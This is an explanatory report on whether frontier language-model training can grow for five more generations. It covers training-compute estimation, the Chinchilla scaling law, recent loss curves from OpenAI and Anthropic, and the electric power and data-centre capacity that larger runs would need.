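# Whether frontier AI models can be scaled for five more generations, and what would stop them

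## Training compute, scaling laws and the size of a generation

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Since 2018, developers of the most capable ones, called frontier models, have improved them largely by using more computation to train them. OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, took roughly fifty million times as many arithmetic operations to train as the company's first GPT model did eight years earlier. It is unclear whether developers can keep this up for about five more generations, and which shortage would stop them first: electric power, chips, money, training text or time. The answer depends heavily on how much computation one generation adds, and the industry has never agreed on a figure.

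### Parameters, tokens and the 6ND rule

A model consists mostly of parameters, which are adjustable numbers that determine its output. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, three words make about four tokens, according to Our World in Data. Training has two stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. The main component of the second stage, post-training, is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and the algorithm strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts.

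Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplications and additions. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second. Training totals are written in scientific notation, in which 1e27 means a 1 followed by 27 zeros.

For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, a short rule gives the training compute C:

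C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is about how many operations per parameter it takes to train on one token. Predicting the token takes about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which then works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, which adds 4. Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models. Its methods page, *Estimation*, uses the same rule with an extra factor for developers who go over their data several times.

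The original transformer of 2017, the ancestor of nearly all current language models, is a good test of the rule because its developers published the details. It had 213 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens. The rule gives 9.6e18 FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0e18. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters in the embedding tables, which turn words into numbers by look-up and need almost no arithmetic. Without them, the rule gives 6.8e18. In a model a thousand times larger, the embeddings are a small fraction of the parameters, so the rule is more accurate.

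Two other mistakes can cause far larger errors. The first is using total parameters for N in a mixture-of-experts model, a common design that sends each token through only some of the parameters. N should count only the active parameters, and using the total can make the compute estimate several times too high. Our World in Data puts GPT-4's training data at almost 13 trillion tokens, and its training compute is usually estimated at about 2e25 FLOP. Under the rule, those figures imply about 260 billion active parameters, whatever the model's full size.

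The other mistake is to forget post-training, which the rule misses if D covers only the pretraining text. This hardly mattered at first, because pretraining took about a hundred times as much compute as post-training in most language models before late 2024, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains. Since then developers have scaled up reinforcement learning very fast, so counting only pretraining can now leave out a substantial part of the total compute.

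### The scaling law

Extra compute has improved models in an unusually regular way. The standard measure is loss, a model's average error in predicting text that it did not see during training, and lower is better. A formula that predicts loss from the size of a training run goes by the name of scaling law. The best-known one comes from a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann, which published it in 2022 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

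L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are parameters and tokens as before. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data because text is partly unpredictable. A / N^α is the added loss from having too few parameters to capture the patterns in the text, and B / D^β is the added loss from training on a limited amount of it. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reports fitted values of E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410 and β = 0.28, estimated from the final losses of the team's own training runs.

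With those exponents, ten times the parameters divides the first penalty by 2.2, and ten times the tokens divides the second by 1.9. A tenfold increase in both therefore removes about half of the reducible loss, and no amount of compute reduces E. Scaling has diminishing returns because each such increase is ten times larger than the last but removes only about half as much loss.

DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. Most of the avoidable error comes from the data term, 0.251. To test the formula, the team trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, the two models used about the same compute (5.0e23 FLOP for Gopher, 5.9e23 for Chinchilla), but Chinchilla's predicted loss is lower, at 1.69 + 0.083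 + 0.163 = 1.936. Even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's data would have a higher predicted loss, 1.941. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most of the tasks the team tried.

The same formula gives the best split of a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens. At the optimum, one per cent more parameters must lower the loss by as much as one per cent more tokens, since otherwise the developer could lower it further by trading one for the other. Combined with C = 6ND, this condition makes N grow as about C^0.46 and D as about C^0.54. Both are close to the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute should have roughly ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens.

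An earlier law, from Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, had implied that parameters should grow much faster than data. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, by Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, reproduced the Kaplan result and traced the disagreement to three technical choices: how to count the computation in the model's last layer, how long to make the warmup at the start of training, and whether to tune the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) separately for each model size. Correcting all three gave a result that agreed with Hoffmann's, so the even split has support from more than one laboratory. The five constants, however, describe DeepMind's data and methods of 2022, and there is little reason to expect them to hold unchanged for a model of 2026. The next section looks at measurements of whether the largest recent runs still follow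 a curve of this shape.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) argues that the C in these laws should be read as "logical compute", the work that the model's mathematics requires, leaving aside most details of how a machine carries it out. This would explain why the laws carry over from one kind of hardware to the next. On this reading, however, the laws contain no information about dollars or megawatts, which depend on efficiency as well as on the exponents. Most limits on scaling are limits on money or power, so a scaling law alone cannot show whether developers can take the next step.

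### How much compute frontier models use

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. That is a doubling every 5.2 months and a factor of about 10,000 over the whole period. Growth since 2010 across a wider set of models has been slightly slower, at 4.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Developers increased compute by running more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones. The cost of a training run has risen about 3.5-fold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The product of these is 5.2, so higher spending accounts for most of the growth and better chips for the rest.

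The most quoted figures for the amount of training compute, as opposed to its growth rate, come from an interactive New York Times article of October 2026, *What Are Data Centers Doing? A Mind-Boggling Amount of Math*. In *AI: AI Loops 101*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) gives them as 18 quintillion operations (about 2e19 FLOP) for GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion (just under 1e27 FLOP) for GPT-6 Astra. The Times figures are based on Epoch AI's estimates, so they are not an independent check on those estimates.

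OpenAI has not published Astra's training compute, so it had to be estimated. The 6ND rule cannot be used because, as Artificial Analysis notes, the company has not disclosed the parameter count. That leaves the hardware method, which multiplies the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the running time, and the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50%, with the rest lost to waiting for memory and for the network between chips.

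OpenAI said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, in its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive said they were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). Each can do about 2.5e15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them do 1e20 FLOP/s and reach 1e27 FLOP in ten million seconds, or 116 days. A four-month training run is quite ordinary, so the Times figure looks plausible, but it is still very uncertain. Sixty days at 30% utilisation would give 4e26 FLOP and 150 days at 50% would give 1.6e27, and the peak speed doubles if OpenAI used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the work.

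Misreading the chip count could easily cause a much larger error. At one point PC Gamer gives the figure as 100,000 server racks, and a rack of this type holds 72 GPUs. Using that figure would make the estimate 72 times too high and mean that the run needed over seven million chips. By comparison, the largest data centre known to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, an older and slower Nvidia chip.

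When even the hardware is secret, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of scores against compute for models whose compute is public, then uses the curve to find the compute that would match the secret model's scores. These estimates can't serve as evidence that compute raises scores, because the method assumes it does, and Epoch AI tells users to leave them out of any such analysis. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* helps identify these estimates because it marks which figures developers reported and which Epoch AI estimated, and by what method.

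Epoch AI grades its training compute estimates at three levels of confidence, with 90% intervals of threefold, tenfold and 31-fold in either direction. It puts GPT-4 in the widest grade because that estimate rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Astra's chip count is better supported than GPT-4's, but the length of its training run is still a guess. About 1e27 FLOP, give or take a factor of three, seems a fair estimate of its training compute.

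Uncertainty on that scale makes it hard to tell whether the fivefold trend still holds. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP. Astra came fourteen months later and used about twice as much compute, whereas the trend implied more than six times as much. Either estimate could be wrong by enough to explain the difference, and a trend through the top five models need not hold between any two of them. Still, the comparison is some evidence that growth has slowed, and fivefold growth each year is not guaranteed.

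### What "five more generations" could mean

OpenAI's version numbers used to be an informal measure of a generation. According to Epoch AI, each whole number in the GPT series meant around 100 times the training compute of the one before. On that scale, GPT-5 would have needed about 2e27 FLOP and GPT-6 about 2e29. Astra is numbered 6 but has about 50 times the compute of GPT-4, which is less than one full generation on the old scale.

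The convention broke down because it required so much compute. A hundredfold increase every two years means tenfold growth every year, twice the rate that Epoch AI has measured. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that a hundredfold increase in a pretraining run would have taken about 800,000 H100 chips running for months, or around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve its users and run experiments.

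The other things people call a generation are smaller increases in compute. Transformer rates an H100 at about three times its predecessor, the A100. Training compute grows even less between model releases, and sometimes it falls. GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out half a year earlier, yet it was better at coding and search. Epoch AI attributes this to new post-training methods. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the new methods performs as well as an earlier model with $200 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and had neither the time nor the spare chips to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 also used less than three times GPT-4's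 training compute.

Counting generations by product name is therefore the most common error, since the names reflect marketing decisions. It is more reliable to divide the later model's estimated training compute by the earlier model's, taking both error ranges into account, and convert the ratio into steps of a stated size. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are two generations apart by name, but the ratio of their training compute is about 50, which is 3.6 threefold steps or 1.7 tenfold steps. The models were released three and a half years apart, so compute grew about threefold a year, again below the general trend.

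The two figures should also cover the same thing. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 counts only the final training run, and GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included. If a large model generates training text for a smaller one, whether the large model's compute counts toward the smaller model's total is debatable. No convention settles this yet, so the best available option is to count the same kinds of compute for both models in a comparison.

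The table starts at 1e27 FLOP and applies five steps of each size. The last column shows how long Colossus 2 would take to complete a single run of the final size, if SpaceXAI used all of it for that run at 40% utilisation.

| Size of one generation | Five of them multiply compute by | Endpoint in FLOP | Time at 5× a year | The final run on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 243 | 2.4e29 | 3.4 years | 13 years |
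| Tenfold | 100,000 | 1e32 | 7.2 years | 5,300 years |
| Hundredfold | 10 billion | 1e37 | 14.3 years | 530 million years |

The same data centre could do a run of Astra's size in about 19 days. Each time in the fourth column is the logarithm of the total factor divided by the logarithm of 5. These times are based on the trend holding throughout, and slower growth would lengthen them all in proportion.

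Compute after five generations differs by a factor of about forty million depending on whether a generation means a threefold or a hundredfold increase. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about chips and power and still disagree about whether five more generations are possible.

Both the threefold and tenfold definitions of a generation are worth testing. A threefold step is about what one new chip design or one round of construction can deliver. The 400,000 GPUs that Huang says will follow Astra's 100,000 would provide slightly more than one such step if OpenAI used them all in a single run of the same length. At the trend rate, five threefold steps would end in early 2030, just within the period for which Epoch AI expects the trend to last. A tenfold step is half a version number on the old GPT scale, the jump OpenAI was aiming for with GPT-4.5, and is closer to what most people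 seem to mean by a new generation. Five tenfold steps at the same rate would take until late 2033, well beyond anything companies have announced.

The hundredfold reading does not need separate analysis. Any limit that rules out 1e32 FLOP, the endpoint of the tenfold reading, also rules out the hundredfold reading's 1e37, and forecasts of chip designs and power grids for 2040 are too imprecise to test the higher figure on its own. It would be worth revisiting only if 1e32 turned out to be easily reachable.

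The uncertainty about Astra's training compute matters much less than the choice of reading. If the true figure is three times higher or lower than 1e27 FLOP, the endpoints shift by the same factor, which equals about eight months of growth at fivefold a year.

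## Checking whether larger training runs still improve models

Shortages of power, chips or money limit progress only if larger training runs still produce better models, because otherwise developers would stop scaling before they ran short. Checking this means testing whether larger runs lower the loss and whether a lower loss makes the model more useful.

### What the scaling law predicts

DeepMind's formula gives a first estimate. It needs the best model size for each compute budget, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives by replacing D with C / 6N and finding the N that gives the lowest loss:

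N = (αA / (βB × 6^β))^(1/(α+β)) × C^(β/(α+β))

With DeepMind's constants, the optimal number of parameters is about 0.6 × C^0.45, where C is training compute in FLOP. A run of 1e27 FLOP, roughly the size of GPT-6 Astra's, should use 0.94 trillion parameters and 178 trillion tokens, assuming that much good text exists. Limited parameters add 0.035 to the loss and limited data adds 0.042, so the reducible loss is 0.077, on top of an irreducible 1.69.

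If the developer keeps parameters and tokens in the best proportion, both penalties shrink at the same rate as compute grows:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) ≈ C^(−0.154)

If each generation is ten times larger than the last, it multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.154, or 0.70, so one generation removes 30% of that loss and five remove 83%. If each is only three times larger, one generation removes 16% and five remove 57%.

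| Tenfold generations after 1e27 FLOP | Predicted loss | Fall from the step before | Reducible loss removed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7665 | | |
| 1 | 1.7437 | 0.0228 | 30% |
| 2 | 1.7277 | 0.0160 | 51% |
| 3 | 1.7165 | 0.0112 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.7086 | 0.0079 | 76% |
| 5 | 1.7031 | 0.0055 | 83% |

Since each fall is only 70% of the one before, the compute needed per unit of improvement rises about fourteenfold with every generation.

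A 100,000-fold increase in compute lowers the loss in the second column by less than 4%, but even a fall that small can come with a large gain in ability. The whole fall, 0.063, is slightly more than the predicted gap of 0.057 between Gopher and Chinchilla. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reports that Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% against 54.4%.

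The least certain number in the calculation is the floor, E, which nobody can measure directly. DeepMind inferred it from how its curve flattened, and even Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.25 above it. If the true floor were 1.60 instead of 1.69, a curve could still match the formula at 1e21 and 1e24 FLOP and differ from it by only about 0.01 in between, which would be hard to notice. Extended to 1e32 FLOP, that curve falls by 0.10 over the five tenfold generations, over 50% more than the original. The floor also depends on the type of text. Code is more predictable than prose, so a floor estimated on one does not apply to the other.

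Extrapolation can be unreliable even when the floor is right. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs with more compute than those used to fit it, and the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. It can give a reasonable estimate for the next generation of models, but is a poor guide to the fifth.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves

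Until recently, nobody outside the leading developers could check whether the formula broadly held for their largest models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own loss measurements for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI tested each as a base model (after pretraining and before reinforcement learning) on the same set of code from its own codebase, which it had held out of training.

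OpenAI reports the results as log-perplexity, which is another name for loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over all the tokens. Reversing the logarithm gives a typical probability for the correct token, which is easier to picture. The levels and abilities in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

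| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Models already trained |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, which OpenAI expects but has not seen |

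The last row is a guess. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level, and OpenAI matched the earlier levels to abilities only after seeing what the models could do.

The fall was very uneven. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen far by GPT-6.2, and an unreleased internal model has a lower loss still. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

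That multiple is uncertain. The second line covers less than a year and a handful of models, and the multiple is so large partly because the first line is nearly flat. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even four times is a big change, and it rules out the simple story that pretraining had reached its floor by 2025.

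On 4 December, Anthropic published its own curve of loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, whose early scaling law Hoffmann's team corrected, is the company's chief science officer. According to Techkoll, METR's reading is that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat. Only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because the companies used different test data.

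### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

The most mundane explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog of research and computing capacity. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, notes that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the codename for a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and then used the computing capacity that had built up. The dates fit, since Spud arrived close to METR's breakpoint and the five or six months between it and GPT-6.2 leave room for another large run of three or four months. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

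GPT-4.5, an older and much larger model that OpenAI released in early 2025, supports the backlog account. It scored about as well as GPT-5.5, which came after loss had begun to fall. A larger run had therefore reached a lower loss during the flat years, and OpenAI then went back to smaller runs. The flat stretch looks more like the result of a decision about where to use compute than of a limit on what compute could do.

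Another possibility is that AI systems are speeding up the research. The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) summarises METR's assessment that the company's progress roughly doubled in speed while growth in its training compute did not speed up. METR guesses that AI assistance was the main cause. If that also happened at OpenAI, some of its lower loss came from better methods, and crediting all of it to larger runs would overstate the return to scale.

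However, METR measured Anthropic's speed-up on an index of benchmark scores, which can rise for other reasons. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a single, roughly twofold speed-up on a similar index, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. OpenAI's came with its first reasoning models, which it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's may have come from the same change a year later. This is a good objection to the AI-assistance explanation at Anthropic, but reinforcement learning cannot explain OpenAI's loss curve, because OpenAI measured its models before that stage of training.

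A larger model may also account for part of Anthropic's speed-up. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that the data match quite well with a jump at the arrival of Mythos, a family of larger models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A return to scale should produce a jump of that kind. But METR could publish only a few of the data points, and several different lines fit them.

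A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can seriously distort a comparison between models. Don't Worry About the Vase warns that the published figures may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer packs 5% more text into each token, an equally good model has about 5% more to predict per token, and its loss rises from 0.91 to about 0.96. That would hide two years of progress at the earlier rate. An uncorrected change in 2024 could have made the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but it could not have produced the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again in the other direction. Measuring loss per character avoids the problem.

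The philosopher Toby Ord has a more serious worry, that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. One of his objections is that recent models train with more emphasis on code. A developer that doubles the share of code in its training text will get a lower loss on code, even if the model improves at nothing else. OpenAI also admits that its held-out set is small.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and his results hardly changed with the choice of text. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't refute it, because OpenAI's private codebase is a narrower test than public code, and OpenAI's training mixture may have shifted more.

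The backlog seems the most likely explanation for OpenAI, with some contribution from AI-assisted research and an unknown amount of distortion from the test set. If the backlog is the main cause, the rate of 0.156 a year should not continue, because a backlog can only clear once, and extending METR's second line for five years would be a mistake.

### Measuring the return to scale itself

All of these curves have dates on the horizontal axis. Developers change the compute, training text and methods together over time, so the curves mix the effects of all three.

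OpenAI's loss fell by 0.15, from 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 for the later model. For a rough estimate of what the next generation would gain, suppose the later model used 50 times GPT-4's compute, as GPT-6 Astra did, and that the exponent of 0.154 in DeepMind's formula applies. If the extra compute caused the whole improvement, it removed 45% of GPT-4's reducible loss. That reducible loss was therefore 0.33, which puts the floor at 0.58, and another tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by 0.054.

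If better methods also made each operation 50 times as effective, which takes about a threefold gain each year for three and a half years, then the same fall of 0.15 removed 70% of the reducible loss. In that case the floor is 0.70, the level at which OpenAI expects its next breakthroughs, and the next tenfold generation would lower the loss by only 0.019. The published points fit both cases equally well, but the predicted gain from the next generation differs almost threefold between them.

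Raschka asks for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would help, but the models would still differ in their methods and training text. A developer could get better evidence by training models at, for example, 1e24, 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP with the same method and mixture of text, fitting a curve to their losses, and recording a prediction for the loss at 1e27 before training that model. If the largest model's loss is on the curve, the return to scale is holding, but if it is above the curve by more than the usual scatter between runs, the return is weakening. Repeating these runs with last year's methods would separate the contribution of research from that of compute.

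The leading developers very probably have such data. Kaplan writes that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and making such forecasts is the main use of a ladder. The curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published include none of this data.

### From lower loss to useful ability

A model can get much better at the tasks customers pay for with almost no change in its pretraining loss, which measures how well it predicts text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to reason at length before answering. If these are scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as they appear to be, the 22-point difference equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier.

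The opposite puzzle appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell much faster but the capability indices showed no matching acceleration. Techkoll describes an explanation that METR researchers proposed on 5 December. They suggest that OpenAI's progress has shifted between improving how well models predict the next token and increasing how much they gain from writing many tokens before they answer. The indices measure both kinds of progress because models can write as much as is useful, while loss measures only next-token prediction. If so, reasoning drove most of the gains in 2024 and 2025, and pretraining contributed a larger share in 2026, while the total rose at a fairly steady rate. METR published this as a hypothesis in a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

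Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of programming tasks that gives models less room to work at length, since they have only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

A forecast depends partly on how much of the recent progress accompanied lower loss. Ivanov fitted the capability scores of his 19 models to base-model loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best models with public parameters overall. About half of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) therefore came from outside pretraining, and the rest accompanied lower loss. The progress from outside pretraining is also the main objection to proposals to pace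 AI development by capping loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmark scores directly with pretraining compute, without using loss. It uses data on about 7,000 model versions to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of compute. On each of six benchmarks, this score followed a curve close to an S-shape as compute increased, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Curves fitted to older models predicted newer ones well on four of the benchmarks. In mathematics, the top-2% score kept rising at fixed compute as post-training improved.

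A flat curve on one old benchmark is weak evidence about whether a larger model can do new things. Scores cannot pass 100%, so every benchmark eventually stops showing gains, and Zhang and colleagues found that scores on some tasks reach a ceiling set by model size well below 100%. It is safer to test on tasks that the best current model mostly fails, and to compare models of different sizes that have had the same post-training. Base models are a poor substitute because larger ones quite often scored below smaller ones in this study, while the best post-trained scores rose much more consistently with compute.

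How well this evidence supports five more generations depends on their size. OpenAI's loss was still falling at around 1,700 times Chinchilla's compute, so it seems reasonable to expect five threefold generations, a further factor of 243, to help too, and to look for the binding limit in supplies. Five tenfold generations, a factor of 100,000, would be a much larger extrapolation. Using DeepMind's constants, the last two of these together lower the loss by 0.013, a reduction that takes 99% of the final run's compute.

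## Estimating the electric power

Every arithmetic operation in a training run takes a little energy. Four numbers and an allowance for overhead therefore give the electric power that a run needs:

power = training compute / (run time × utilisation × operations per joule) × overhead

A watt is one joule per second, so the result is in watts. Operations per joule is the chips' peak speed divided by the power of the servers that hold them. Utilisation matters because a chip waiting for data still takes up capacity. Overhead covers cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses an overhead factor of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most other operators. The usual unit is the gigawatt (GW), a billion watts, enough for roughly a million American homes.

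The servers at Colossus 2 need about 946 megawatts (MW) to provide the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. An H100 does about 1e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the site can do about 1.6e12 FLOP per joule. This is a good estimate of the efficiency of the chips that companies are now installing.

A chip's rated power understates the power needed to run it in an AI data centre, because GPUs account for only about 40% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, but it needs about 1,700 with its share of the servers, network and cooling, so an estimate based on the rated power is less than half the correct size. The 1,700 watts already include cooling, so applying the overhead factor as well counts it twice.

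### The power for five generations

Take a run of 180 days (1.56e7 seconds) at 40% utilisation, with an overhead of 1.2. Five threefold generations end at 2.4e29 FLOP:

2.4e29 / (1.56e7 × 0.4 × 1.6e12) = 2.4e10 watts

That is 24 GW for the servers and 29 GW with overhead. After five tenfold generations, a run would use 1e32 FLOP and need 12,000 GW. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, around 3% of global electricity demand. This implies that world demand would average about 3,600 GW, less than a third of what the 1e32 FLOP run would need.

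Chips will be more efficient by the time anyone attempts runs of this size. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) with Epoch AI, reports that efficiency rose 26% a year across 47 chips from 2010 to 2023, and 40% a year across nine widely used AI chips since 2019. Evidence from recent data centres supports the higher rate. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten. This implies 43% more computation per joule each year, although two years is a short period and covers only one major change of chip. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could also double efficiency once.

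The table applies these gains over 3.4 years for the smaller run and 7.2 years for the larger, which is how long it would take to reach each size at fivefold growth per year.

| Efficiency of the chips | 2.4e29 FLOP | 1e32 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| As installed now | 29 GW | 12,000 GW |
| 26% better each year | 13 GW | 2,300 GW |
| 40% better each year | 9 GW | 1,100 GW |
| 40% better each year, plus 8-bit arithmetic | 5 GW | 540 GW |

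The last column is optimistic, since physical limits on chip efficiency may slow the gains before 2034. Run time affects the power needed as much as efficiency does. A 100-day run, about the length of many recent ones, would need 1.8 times the power shown in every cell. Slower growth in compute would reduce the power needed, because chips would have longer to improve. At threefold growth a year, the smaller run would come in five years and need about 5 GW, even without 8-bit arithmetic.

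EPRI reached a similar range from growth rates. It started from about 100 MW for the largest training run in early 2025, then divided the expected growth in training compute (4.2-fold a year) by the yearly growth in efficiency (33 to 52%) and in run length (10 to 20%). On these assumptions, the power for one frontier run grows 2.2 to 2.9-fold a year and reaches 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Extending the growth of AI supercomputers since 2019 gives about 9 GW for the leading system in 2030.

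In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would need 6 GW. It started with the 27 MW used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, multiplied by 5,000 for the extra compute, and divided by 24 for better chips, 8-bit arithmetic and longer runs. These estimates agree fairly well, but they rely on much of the same Epoch AI data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

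EPRI also warns that its factors depend on one another. A developer with more efficient chips, for example, may train a larger model and save no power. So far the forecast looks high. The formula above gives about 190 MW for GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 GPUs, while even EPRI's slowest growth rate implies about 330 MW by mid-2026. The true number of GPUs was higher, so the gap may be smaller.

### What existing and planned sites can supply

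In November 2026, the largest working AI data centre by power was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, with about 1,037 MW for its servers. Colossus 2 was second, followed by OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824 MW. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and cooling equipment, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is the largest under construction and should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028.

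A 180-day run using all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 could do 9.4e27 FLOP, two threefold generations beyond Astra. Fairwater could do 2.3e28 FLOP even with today's chips, nearly three generations beyond Astra. The power for the next two or three threefold generations already exists or is under construction.

It is less clear whether a single site could power the fifth generation. A 9 GW run needs about 7.6 GW for its servers. If the record for one site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 18 GW in early 2030, which is more than enough. But going from New Carlisle's present size to Fairwater's by mid-2028 would mean doubling only every 16 months, and at that pace the record would reach about 6 GW, which is too little. Companies could still exceed that pace with sites they have yet to start, since a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

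That much power would be hard to find in one place. The largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, and Epoch AI judged in a 2024 study that local supply was unlikely to exceed 10 GW anywhere. Developers would probably have to spread the training run over several sites, which would work only if those sites could exchange data fast enough.

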